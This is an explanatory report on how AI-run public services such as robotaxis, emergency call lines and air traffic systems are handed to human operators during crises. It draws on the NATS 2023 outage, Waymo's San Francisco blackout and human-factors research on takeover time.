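# Handing an AI-run public service to a human operator during a crisis

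## What does it mean to hand an AI-run service to a person?

In a handover, an automated system passes a running task to a person, with the authority, controls, understanding and capacity to do it. In public services, the task may be driving a taxi, balancing a power grid or answering emergency calls. A handover usually happens because the system has broken down, somebody suspects that it has gone wrong, or a case has come up that its designers did not foresee. Operators of such services tend to rely on people as the fallback, which keeps a service going, usually at a lower level, when its main system is out of use.

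Much of what researchers know about handovers comes from pilots, air traffic controllers and power-plant crews, who have supervised automation for decades. Their machines mostly followed rules that engineers had written. Most systems now called AI use machine learning, so they derive their behaviour from data. The best-known kind are large language models, which take in and produce ordinary language. Machine learning makes a handover harder in one respect, because no engineer can list in advance all the conditions under which such a system will fail. A language model can also produce a fluent account of its own trouble, which is a new kind of help, but its value is uncertain.

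### Four things that have to pass

Authority is the right to decide and to act. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote staff who advise its cars when they need support. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), these agents do not steer, and only an Event Response Team in the United States can move a stopped car. An agent in the Philippines, where Waymo has two of its four centres, may understand why a car is blocking a street but would still have to find a colleague to move it. There may be good reasons for this limit, but it means the first person to hear of a problem cannot always end it.

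A person taking over an AI-run service needs working controls as well as the authority to use them. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies therefore advise critical infrastructure operators who buy such devices to specify when they can disable the AI features, and to keep that decision for themselves. If a waterworks neglects this, an engineer with full authority could be unable to control a pump that takes its settings from a vendor's cloud.

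Understanding here means situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who has been watching automation instead of doing the task, and has lost track of it, is out of the loop. That person can have the right workstation and permissions and still close the wrong valve. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose their manual skills if they rely heavily on AI, and that they may misread its output. They recommend teaching staff to check that output against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

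Capacity is the ability to do work as fast as it arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio can work as long as few cars need help at the same time. Waymo does not employ the agents to drive the cars, and 70 people could not drive the whole fleet.

Assembling all four takes time. Takeover time is the period from the first notice of a handover until the person is acting effectively, which may be well after they first touch the controls.

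### Three ways of failing

A system can stop working. One evening in September 2024, Seoul's system for receiving calls to 119, the Korean number for fire and ambulance, broke down for 45 minutes. The city sent an alert asking residents to report emergencies to 112 instead, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul 119 Call Center Disabled for 45 Minutes*. Neither that system nor the flight-planning software that failed at NATS, Britain's air traffic service, in August 2023 was described as AI. One advantage of a stop is that people soon notice it and know there is something to take over, even if they lack the staff or equipment to do so.

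A system can also fail silently, continuing to run while producing wrong output that looks normal. CISA and its partners describe one cause, model drift, in which a plant changes its process, the incoming data no longer resemble the model's training data, and the model becomes less accurate. This may not trigger an alarm, and without one nobody knows to take over, even if the control room has the authority and spare capacity to do so. The agencies urge particular caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because a problem there can grow before operators notice it.

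The system may also work as its designers intended but send people more requests than they can handle. An escalation is an automated system's request for a person to decide or take over. Each escalation is prudent on its own, but a flood or a power cut can push hundreds of cases beyond the system's competence in the same few minutes. The requests then arrive together, as they did from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. A more cautious design makes this worse because it sends more cases to the same few people.

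### Services that can pause and services that cannot

The harm a failure causes depends a good deal on whether the service has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without causing further harm. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction hasn't reached a safe state, but one that parks out of traffic has, and its passenger loses some time while a person works out what to do. In some industrial uses of AI, a failure is less harmful still. If a model that forecasts generator faults goes down, the generator keeps running and engineers can go back to inspecting it on a fixed schedule.

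An emergency line has nothing comparable. People still have heart attacks while the software restarts, and a caller left waiting is already coming to harm. Seoul's fallback in 2024, diverting calls to 112, moved them to other call-takers but didn't reduce the number of calls. Power and water are in between, because operators can often shut down a single pump or turbine safely, but a city can't go long without electricity or water.

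CISA and its partners note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures. They advise operators to specify in those procedures how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and at what level of poor performance the plant should return to conventional automation or manual work. The advice is not binding, and it includes no evidence of how many operators have followed it.

### What AI runs at the end of 2026

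Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI doing the work of a transport service. Waymo reported over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. People still assist the cars remotely, but outsiders know little about what they do. US Senator Edward Markey wrote that month to seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles, asking how often their staff intervene and how long the connection to the car takes. His office found that the delay varied by company. Every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent, but in the office's view, a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. Handing control to a person can introduce errors as well as correct them, because a person with a poor view of the scene can mislead a machine that was responding correctly.

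In power and water, the published evidence points mainly to AI that monitors equipment and advises operators. CISA and its partners list both established and potential uses, including models that spot anomalies in sensor data, predict which equipment will need repair and recommend actions to operators. A few modern controllers run small models for jobs such as balancing loads. Language models are used mostly in business offices, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. Korea's state water company has more ambitious plans and has signed a memorandum with OpenAI to develop AI for water management, according to Rzeczpospolita's *OpenAI zdobywa nowy miliardowy rynek. Porozumienie z władzami Korei Południowej*, but the memorandum doesn't change how the waterworks run now.

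Call centres have moved faster, mainly on non-emergency lines. A March 2025 CISA overview reports that an AI assistant in Jefferson County, Colorado, was processing up to 40 per cent of calls for service on administrative lines. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* reports that an AI voice in Lake County, Indiana, took more than 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months while a member of staff checked its work. Its maker says it has handled as many as 300 calls at once in training, which is more than any shift of call-takers could take over.

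Norfolk, Virginia, switched on a similar system in September 2026. Its manager told WVTF that non-emergency calls reaching staff had fallen by about a third (*Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?*, 2026), and told WTKR that the AI was handling over 40 per cent of non-emergency calls (*Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*). Trained people still answer 911 there, and he does not expect that to change during his career. Salt Lake County planned to start its own non-emergency agent on 4 December 2026, and the centre's director said that anyone who dials 911 will still get a live dispatcher (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). In Norfolk, however, the same staff answer both lines, so if the AI fails during a storm, its callers go to the people who are taking emergency calls.

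Seoul has gone further, though it is hard to tell exactly how far. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul introduces AI 119 call system in national first* (2025) describes a pilot in which an AI "callbot" could take up to 240 queued emergency calls at once, in a control room with 12 to 24 staff. It asked callers what had happened and where, and passed urgent cases to a person. In four months it handled 11,434 reports and classed 2,250 of them as emergencies. 김 (2026) reports in *최정은 서울시의원 “119 AI 시스템 관련 명확한 현황 파악과 철저한 사업 보고”* that in November 2026 a city councillor, Choi Jung-eun, complained that official papers listed the AI as "in operation" when the system that takes citizens' reports directly was still being tested and had not yet reached its pilot. The head of the city's fire and disaster headquarters conceded that the description had been unclear. Choi may have meant the larger successor that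 the city had planned for the second half of 2026, which would reconcile the two accounts, but neither confirms this.

### The New Orleans 911 tool

A similar confusion about New Orleans reached the national press. In July, Tyler (2026) reported in the Shreveport Times that AI was now answering emergency calls in the city. The story's headline, *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, continued "instead of a human". Further down, Tyler explained that the AI asks callers about a known incident and transfers anyone calling about something else to a person. Larger outlets repeated the headline version, and worried residents called their council members.

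The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 centre, published a rebuttal, *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), that describes a much smaller role for the tool. In use since autumn 2023, the tool answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that has already been reported. It names the crash and asks whether the caller is ringing about it. Any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. If the caller says yes, the tool tells them that the centre knows about the crash and to stay on the line if they are involved or have something to add.

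The agency uses the tool because each car crash brings 20 or more calls, and someone reporting a heart attack would otherwise wait behind them, its director, Karl Fasold, said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. He estimates in GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* that the tool saves his call-takers at least two hours a day, and the agency says it is about 40 per cent short of full staffing.

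The design is a cautious form of handover because the default is a person with the authority and equipment to act. Its weak point is capacity. The tool is used only when all operators are busy, so a caller it returns to the queue joins when nobody is free. Understanding of the incident can also suffer. In the Bourbon Street attack of January 2025, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd, the AI answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a person, and the system listed the incident as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. Fasold did not attribute that label to the AI, and it is not obvious how the first calls about an attack met the condition that a crash had already been reported.

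Although twenty seconds is short and this is only one case, it shows why Fasold restricts the tool so tightly. In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), he is relaxed about AI on 311, the city's information line, where a mistake is an inconvenience, but he says someone could die if it made a mistake on 911.

### An invented city in a storm

No city is known to have handed all its ambulance calls to an AI, so this section uses an invented example to show the full problem. Suppose an AI system sorts a city's ambulance calls into urgent calls and calls that can wait. A storm brings 240 calls an hour, 48 of them urgent. Together, the call-takers on shift can handle 60 an hour. The numbers are made up, but the share of urgent calls, one in five, is close to the share that Seoul's callbot classed as emergencies.

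The label that the AI puts on a call is a diagnosis, which here means any system output that identifies a problem or classifies a case, such as a network fault, a patient's condition or the urgency of a call. Trust is a call-taker's belief that the system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. A call-taker who doubts the labels may still rely on them because there is no time to do anything else. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability in the current conditions, so trust that was well founded on a hundred ordinary evenings may be badly calibrated in the storm. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

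Two further terms describe how people come to miss a system's errors. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants. An example is a supervisor who stops sampling the calls marked "can wait" because the labels have always been right. Automation bias means letting a system's advice replace your own search for evidence, so that you miss what the system misses or act on its wrong advice. An example is a call-taker who reads "minor fall" on the screen and never asks whether the patient is breathing normally.

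While the AI sorts calls correctly, the crew can keep up, because it can handle 60 calls in the hour and only 48 are urgent. If the AI stops, all 240 calls reach the crew unsorted, and call-takers who answer at random will get to about 12 of the 48 urgent ones in that hour. If the AI fails silently, some of the urgent calls are marked "can wait" while the crew works through what looks like a manageable list. If the storm produces so many odd cases that the AI escalates more than one call in four, the crew falls behind even though no part of the system has broken.

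## Can people carry the load that the system was carrying?

In two well-documented failures, people could do only part of the system's work. NATS and Waymo both staff their control rooms to handle the exceptions that a machine passes on, so their crews are far too small to do everything the machine normally does. Such a crew can still run a reduced service safely if somebody cuts demand to match. NATS did this in August 2023, when it lost the conventional, non-AI software that processes Britain's flight plans. In December 2025, Waymo's AI-driven robotaxis sent remote staff more requests than the staff could answer promptly, and the company suspended its San Francisco service about an hour later.

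### How one flight plan stopped the software at NATS

An airline that wants to cross controlled airspace files a flight plan, which gives the aircraft's type, speed and route. Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, adds more waypoints (named points along the route) and forwards the plan to NATS. A program there picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it towards the controllers' screens. The program handled 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed.

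At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's route included a waypoint with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol had added other waypoints, including Deauville in France, which has the same code. The program found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for its exit point. It rejected two candidates because the airline had not listed them. It then tried Deauville and accepted it because "DVL" was in the airline's list, although that entry meant Devil's Lake. This placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

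The program could not process this route and shut itself down, which kept faulty data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, applied the same logic to the same plan and shut down as well. Both were down within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which protected NATS against equipment failure, but it ran the same software and so had the same flaw.

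NATS argued that a full stop was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel disagreed, holding that the software should have been designed to set the bad plan aside. Evidence that NATS submitted about five weeks after the panel's report supports the panel's view. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 version of the program would have sent this plan to a person and continued processing the rest. The version that the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, rewrote in 2021 lacked the check that made this possible, and NATS had not known that the check existed. With the check in place, staff would have had only one plan to handle manually that morning.

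### Seven terminals and four hours of data

Without automatic processing, staff had to type in flight data by hand. NATS's control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Together the terminals could handle about 60 plans an hour, less than a tenth of the usual flow. The other centre, Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter full plans. NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more people on its roster to match 80 per cent of the software's output by hand, and that so much typing would introduce more errors.

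NATS's main flight-data system always holds the next four hours of flight plans, so controllers did not lose their information when the program stopped. But the stored plans went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so the people at the terminals gave priority to updating flights already in the air. NATS estimates that manual updating can keep up for only about two hours, however much data is stored. In its final investigation, NATS found that some staff did not know this and had expected to limit traffic only towards the end of the four hours.

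The typing load also grew during the morning. Neighbouring control centres sent messages about aircraft that would reach UK airspace within 30 to 40 minutes, and for many of these NATS lacked the latest plan. Staff had to enter those plans first. Airlines also tend to file new plans to get round any disruption, and every change adds work at the same seven terminals.

### Four hours to reach the right engineers

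The engineers on site received an alarm immediately. Each looks after 50 to 60 systems and knows none in depth. They tried restarting the software at 08:59, and at 09:06 they called the specialist on duty, who was at home because of the holiday. He worked remotely until 10:12, when he and the duty manager agreed that he should come in for a full restart of the hardware, which required someone on site. Road traffic delayed his arrival until 11:47, and the restart then failed.

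At 11:53 the team contacted NATS's own design expert, who did not recognise the error message. At 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, the expert called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, whose engineers had a remedy by 12:58.

The engineers at NATS had misunderstood the fault. Flight plans reach the program through a message switch, which can hold them in a queue. After the shutdown, an operator set up a queue to hold back new plans, and the engineers concluded that no data was reaching the program. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults. But the bad plan was in a different queue, which released its contents automatically whenever the connection came back. Every time the engineers reconnected the program, it received the same plan and shut down again.

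The program's log showed that something had gone wrong and when, but did not identify the flight plan responsible. NATS's experts knew the program and the switch as separate systems, while the supplier had built both and understood how they interacted. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel also criticised how the response was organised. No single person was in charge of the whole incident, and the engineers followed a procedure that took them through each level of expertise in turn. NATS accepted that calling the supplier earlier would most likely have shortened the outage.

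The remedy was also delayed. The program was ready 26 minutes after the switch, partly because the specialist could not log in. By then he understood the problem and had the authority to act, but the only server running did not hold the password database, so his correct password did not work.

### Cutting traffic to what people could handle

While the engineers searched for the fault, the operations managers decided at 10:00 what traffic limits they would need if it persisted. From 11:00 they allowed 360 flights an hour into UK airspace, about three-quarters of the expected traffic. They cut this to 60 at 12:30, as the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 13:00. According to NATS, they based each limit on how quickly staff could type in flight data. The final limit was below the 60 plans an hour that staff could enter at the terminals, probably because the limits applied only to departures from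 Europe and nearby countries. Staff also had to type in data for aircraft already over the Atlantic, which could not be held back.

The limits kept the traffic safe. NATS searched its radar and safety records for the day and found no safety incident caused by the failure, and the panel accepted this finding. Staff also identified 365 flights that they could safely exempt from the limits. In its preliminary report a week later, NATS (2023) counted 5,592 flights in UK airspace that day, about a quarter fewer than the 7,536 forecast.

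Much of the work that NATS shed went to airlines, airports and passengers. The panel estimated that the failure cost £75 million to £100 million in total and affected over 700,000 people. NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports more than three hours after the failure, and some regional airports learned of it from BBC News. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 and the last limit ended at 18:03, but Bristol Airport was still dealing with displaced crews and aircraft a week later.

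### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

NATS had four hours of stored data to draw on while it decided what to do, but a robotaxi waiting at a junction has no such reserve. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The agents advise the cars but do not drive them or watch them continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice.

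On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 PM the cars' requests to human agents rose well above normal, and the agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

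Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, so fewer than 64 ended with someone fetching the car. Waymo knew of two cars that police or other emergency crews had moved. The company cautions that dark signals did not cause all the stops. Some came from traffic jams, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine waits behind a stationary vehicle, but Waymo does not say how many.

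Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, and attributed the trouble to a concentrated spike in requests for confirmation. The rule that made cars send them dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked during smaller power cuts. Such a rule is a sensible precaution in a small fleet, where each request takes an agent a few seconds, but in a much larger fleet it can produce more requests than the agents have time for.

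Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the number of agents on duty, so it is hard to tell how short-staffed the company was. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The closest available figure is Waymo's ratio from two months later, which was 70 agents for 3,000 cars.

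A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of agents may not fully explain the delays. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place between noon and 5:55 PM, there would have been about 20 a minute. Even if a car had sought confirmation every time, 70 agents would each have had three and a half minutes per request. Staffing that evening may have been quite different, many agents would have been helping cars in other cities, and the requests did not arrive evenly. Still, another possible explanation is that Waymo's system assigned requests to agents poorly.

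Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor method of ranking and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He labelled this speculation. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who responds to the car at the back of such a line can't get it moving until someone has dealt with the car at the front, and software that treats every car as a separate case won't show the agent which car is at the front.

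Waymo has since made two changes, neither of which adds people. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. With fewer requests, the cars cross more junctions without a human check, and how much safety is lost depends on how good the checks were. Agents do make mistakes, and federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

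### How fast a backlog grows

The same arithmetic applies to flight plans, robotaxis and emergency calls. If work arrives faster than people can handle it, the backlog grows each hour by the difference:

growth in backlog per hour = arrivals per hour − human capacity per hour

Assuming NATS received 750 flight plans in a normal busy hour, and the seven terminals could handle 60, the shortfall was 690 plans an hour before managers restricted traffic. Four hours at that rate would have left 2,760 plans waiting, or 46 hours of work for the terminals. Once engineers had restored the program, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes.

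In the invented city of the previous section, a storm brings 240 ambulance calls an hour, 48 of them urgent, and the crew can answer 60 an hour. The table shows how well the crew can keep up, depending on which calls it has to answer.

| Situation | Arrivals per hour | Human capacity per hour | Growth in backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS before traffic limits | 750 | 60 | 690 |
| Ambulance crew, all calls | 240 | 60 | 180 |
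| Ambulance crew, urgent calls only, perfect sorting | 48 | 60 | none |
| Ambulance crew, one in ten non-urgent calls also marked urgent | 67 | 60 | 7 |

A backlog quickly leads to long waits. After one hour of unsorted calls, 180 people are in the queue, and if the crew answers in order, the next caller will wait three hours. If the storm ends after two hours, with 360 callers waiting, and new calls drop to 40 an hour, the crew can clear 20 old calls an hour and needs 18 hours to catch up. In practice some callers would give up and others would ring again, so the real figure could be lower or higher. Takeover time makes the start worse, because people have almost no capacity until they are acting effectively, and 60 calls build up in a quarter of an hour of confusion.

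The crew can handle only 12 calls an hour beyond the 48 urgent ones, so it has to be able to trust the AI's sorting. If the AI wrongly marks more than one in 16 of the 192 non-urgent calls an hour as urgent, as a cautious system easily could, the crew falls behind.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous and harder to find. Suppose the AI marks five of the 48 urgent calls "can wait". The crew answers the other 43 and has time for 17 more. If it picks those at random from the 197 calls marked "can wait", its chance of reaching even one of the five is only a little better than one in three. To check every label, the crew would have to speak to every caller, and it can't answer 240 calls an hour. When people can't do all the work, they have to rely on part of what the AI has done, or on a cruder rule, to decide what to leave undone.

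### When everyone needs help at once

If each of 3,000 robotaxis needs an agent 1 per cent of the time, an average of 30 cars will need one at any moment. Chance alone will rarely push that number much above 45, so a team of 70 is more than enough. But if a blackout covers the district where 800 of the cars are driving, and those cars then need an agent 10 per cent of the time, they will occupy 80 agents. The other 2,200 cars will still need 22, leaving the team 32 people short. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a team that has been more than large enough for months can suddenly be too small.

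Crises produce this pattern because one event affects many machines at once. A power cut knocks out hundreds of traffic lights, and cars running the same software all have trouble with the same situation. A storm makes emergency calls both more frequent and less typical. The event can also reduce the help available. Smith points out that if the San Francisco power cut had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have reached their remote agents.

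AI services can also fail together. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had trouble on 3 September 2026. 24hod.sk's *Výpadok zasiahol viacero služieb umelej inteligencie, časť už obnovili* (2026), a Slovak news agency report based on PCMag's coverage, put the ChatGPT outage at about 24 minutes. By the time of the report, Gemini had also recovered, Claude was returning model by model, and Grok was still warning users of problems. Nobody had identified a common cause, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, denied that its services were to blame. The report mentions no public service that lost its AI that day, but a call centre that used one of these models with another as its fallback could have lost both, much as NATS lost two copies of one program.

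Ten weeks later a run of failures hit American infrastructure. On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. A fault had disrupted communications at 17 of its 22 en-route control centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026), so at most five could help the others. Airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights that day and over 5,000 the next.

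Officials quickly ruled out SMART, an AI tool the FAA had recently introduced, as the cause of the nationwide ground stop (Ryan (2026), *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead blamed a router that had failed during routine maintenance (Boggs (2026), *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) attributes the stoppage to misconfigured new equipment that flooded older, slower systems with data. The routers' manufacturer says they did not fail. Four days after the stoppage, Duffy conceded that the root cause was still unclear.

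Within days of the ground stop, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had outages. Officials and companies blamed configuration errors and faulty updates, and played down the possibility that a cyberattack or AI agents were the cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*. Some experts thought this was premature. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how a company that did not know the cause could rule out an attack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely but not impossible that a common agent was behind the failures.

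Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, suggested that the outages could have happened without an attack, because many organisations were repairing and upgrading old systems at the same time. Senator Mark Warner linked the rush to AI, which can now find security flaws so quickly, and in so many systems, that owners feel they must fix all the flaws at once. If he is right, AI contributed to the outages without running any of the services that failed. As of 18 November, nobody had shown that the failures shared a cause.

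Many simultaneous repairs would strain the specialists whom operators call when their own staff are stuck. NATS got its answer 19 minutes after it reached its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft. The supplier's group has air traffic products in about 150 countries, and if a bad update had stopped several of those products that morning, NATS might have had to wait longer.

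## How long does it take a person to take over, and what goes wrong first?

Even a crew that is large enough for the work can do little of it until its members know what they are facing. Takeover time has four parts. A person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The takeover comes soon enough only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before harm

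with both sides counted from the first sign that the system gives, such as an alarm. A silent failure gives no such sign, so most of the time before harm may have passed before anybody has a reason to look.

The four parts can take very different amounts of time. At NATS in August 2023, engineers noticed the failure at once but took almost four and a half hours to find a remedy. NATS could tolerate the delay because it had stored data and could cut traffic.

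An ambulance service has much less slack. Suppose the AI in the invented city stops during the storm, and the crew spends ten minutes finding out which callers the AI had already dealt with, what it had promised them, and whether the labels on the screen are still current. With 48 urgent calls an hour, 8 arrive in those ten minutes, mixed in with 32 others. Even if somebody could pick out the 8 at once, keeping up with new urgent calls would leave the crew capacity for only 12 more calls an hour, so clearing the 8 would take 40 minutes. If nobody can, the crew will spend the same 40 minutes answering the first 40 callers in turn, while another 160 join the queue.

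The condition has to hold for each caller separately, because someone with a broken wrist can wait ten minutes and someone whose heart has stopped can't.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, is the best-known account of why people take over badly. In Bainbridge's account, designers automate whatever they can specify in advance and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do those tasks.

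Her next premise is that manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching automation, experts may be no better than novices when they take over. Such operators will also find it hard to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy correction is making a gauge swing.

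Operators also gradually forget how the plant behaves. People recall most quickly what they use often, and they build working knowledge by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on skills from years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a well-practised operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. According to Bainbridge, this picture consists of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out, so it can't be read off the instruments. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation quickly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

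Controlling an automated plant takes unusual actions when something goes wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the operator should then be more skilled than average and have less to do. But automation tends to leave the operator out of practice and suddenly overloaded. It can also hide the fault at first. For example, a controller that keeps compensating for a leak will hold the readings steady until it can compensate no further, and by then the operator may be unable to bring the process back under control.

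Bainbridge offered few measurements, and her argument applies more to some services than to others. She acknowledged that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice. In Norfolk and New Orleans, people still answer most emergency calls, so the staff are unlikely to forget how. Her argument fits the invented city better, because the AI there sorts every call and people might go months without sorting one. She also mentioned a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present, so some staff evidently preferred to do the work themselves.

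More than 40 years later, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that automation needs skilled supervisors, because unskilled ones would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

### Experiments on people who are out of the loop

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people cope when automation fails during a navigation task. Participants had help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When it failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions, and people who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Expert systems are an early form of AI that does not learn from data, but these findings are about the people using them. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the out-of-the-loop problem into two parts, detecting that a system has failed and understanding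 what state it is in. These correspond to the first two parts of takeover time.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it does more of a given job, or if it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the team ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

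| Outcome | Studies | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people return to manual work | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to make routine work better and easier, but to make people worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The results varied a good deal, and in two of the 11 studies of awareness, people were more aware with more automation. Tau measures only how consistently the results point in one direction, not how many more seconds or errors a manager should expect.

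The harm seemed greatest when a system went beyond analysing the situation and began choosing the action, probably because a person who still has to choose stays familiar with the situation. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test a return to manual work, so it is a reason for caution but not enough to establish a general rule.

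### Do the results hold for professionals?

Most of the 18 experiments used students who had learned the task just to take part. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four used anyone else, and that one of those four used military staff working outside their own field. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual work, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

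Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own study, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator. More automation did not improve the operators' routine performance or change their workload, but it did improve their situation awareness, contrary to the pattern in the meta-analysis. The reported figures did not cover a return to manual work, so they do not show how these operators would have coped with a breakdown.

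Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then set out to test the lumberjack effect directly with expert operators, and concluded in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the trade-offs were absent. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in that study but denied that it was a fair test. They have since conceded that their own meta-analysis had too few real operators in realistic settings.

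Other studies of control work don't settle the question. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lowered operators' workload, but reduced their situation awareness. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested experts in a complex simulation and reports confirming some of the laboratory results.

Professionals may well cope better than students, but it is hard to say by how much. The professionals in the studies had learned their trade before they used the automation being tested, or had at least trained on it for far longer than students do. If Bainbridge was right about later generations, these professionals' results may overstate how well people who have only ever supervised an automated system would cope.

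### What drivers recover first

The most precise measurements of takeover come from studies of driving. Nearly all of these studies use simulators, in which a program follows a lane and keeps its distance, so the findings are about people rather than any particular AI. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 takeover studies in 2019 and found that drivers usually responded within a few seconds, faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a device. But the studies generally timed a driver's first action, such as touching the brake, which may come well before the driver is acting effectively.

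Averages also hide how long the slowest people take. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers chose when to take over in calm conditions, and their times ranged from about 2 seconds to about 26. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, notes that drivers in that study who had been reading reacted more slowly but steered just as steadily afterwards.

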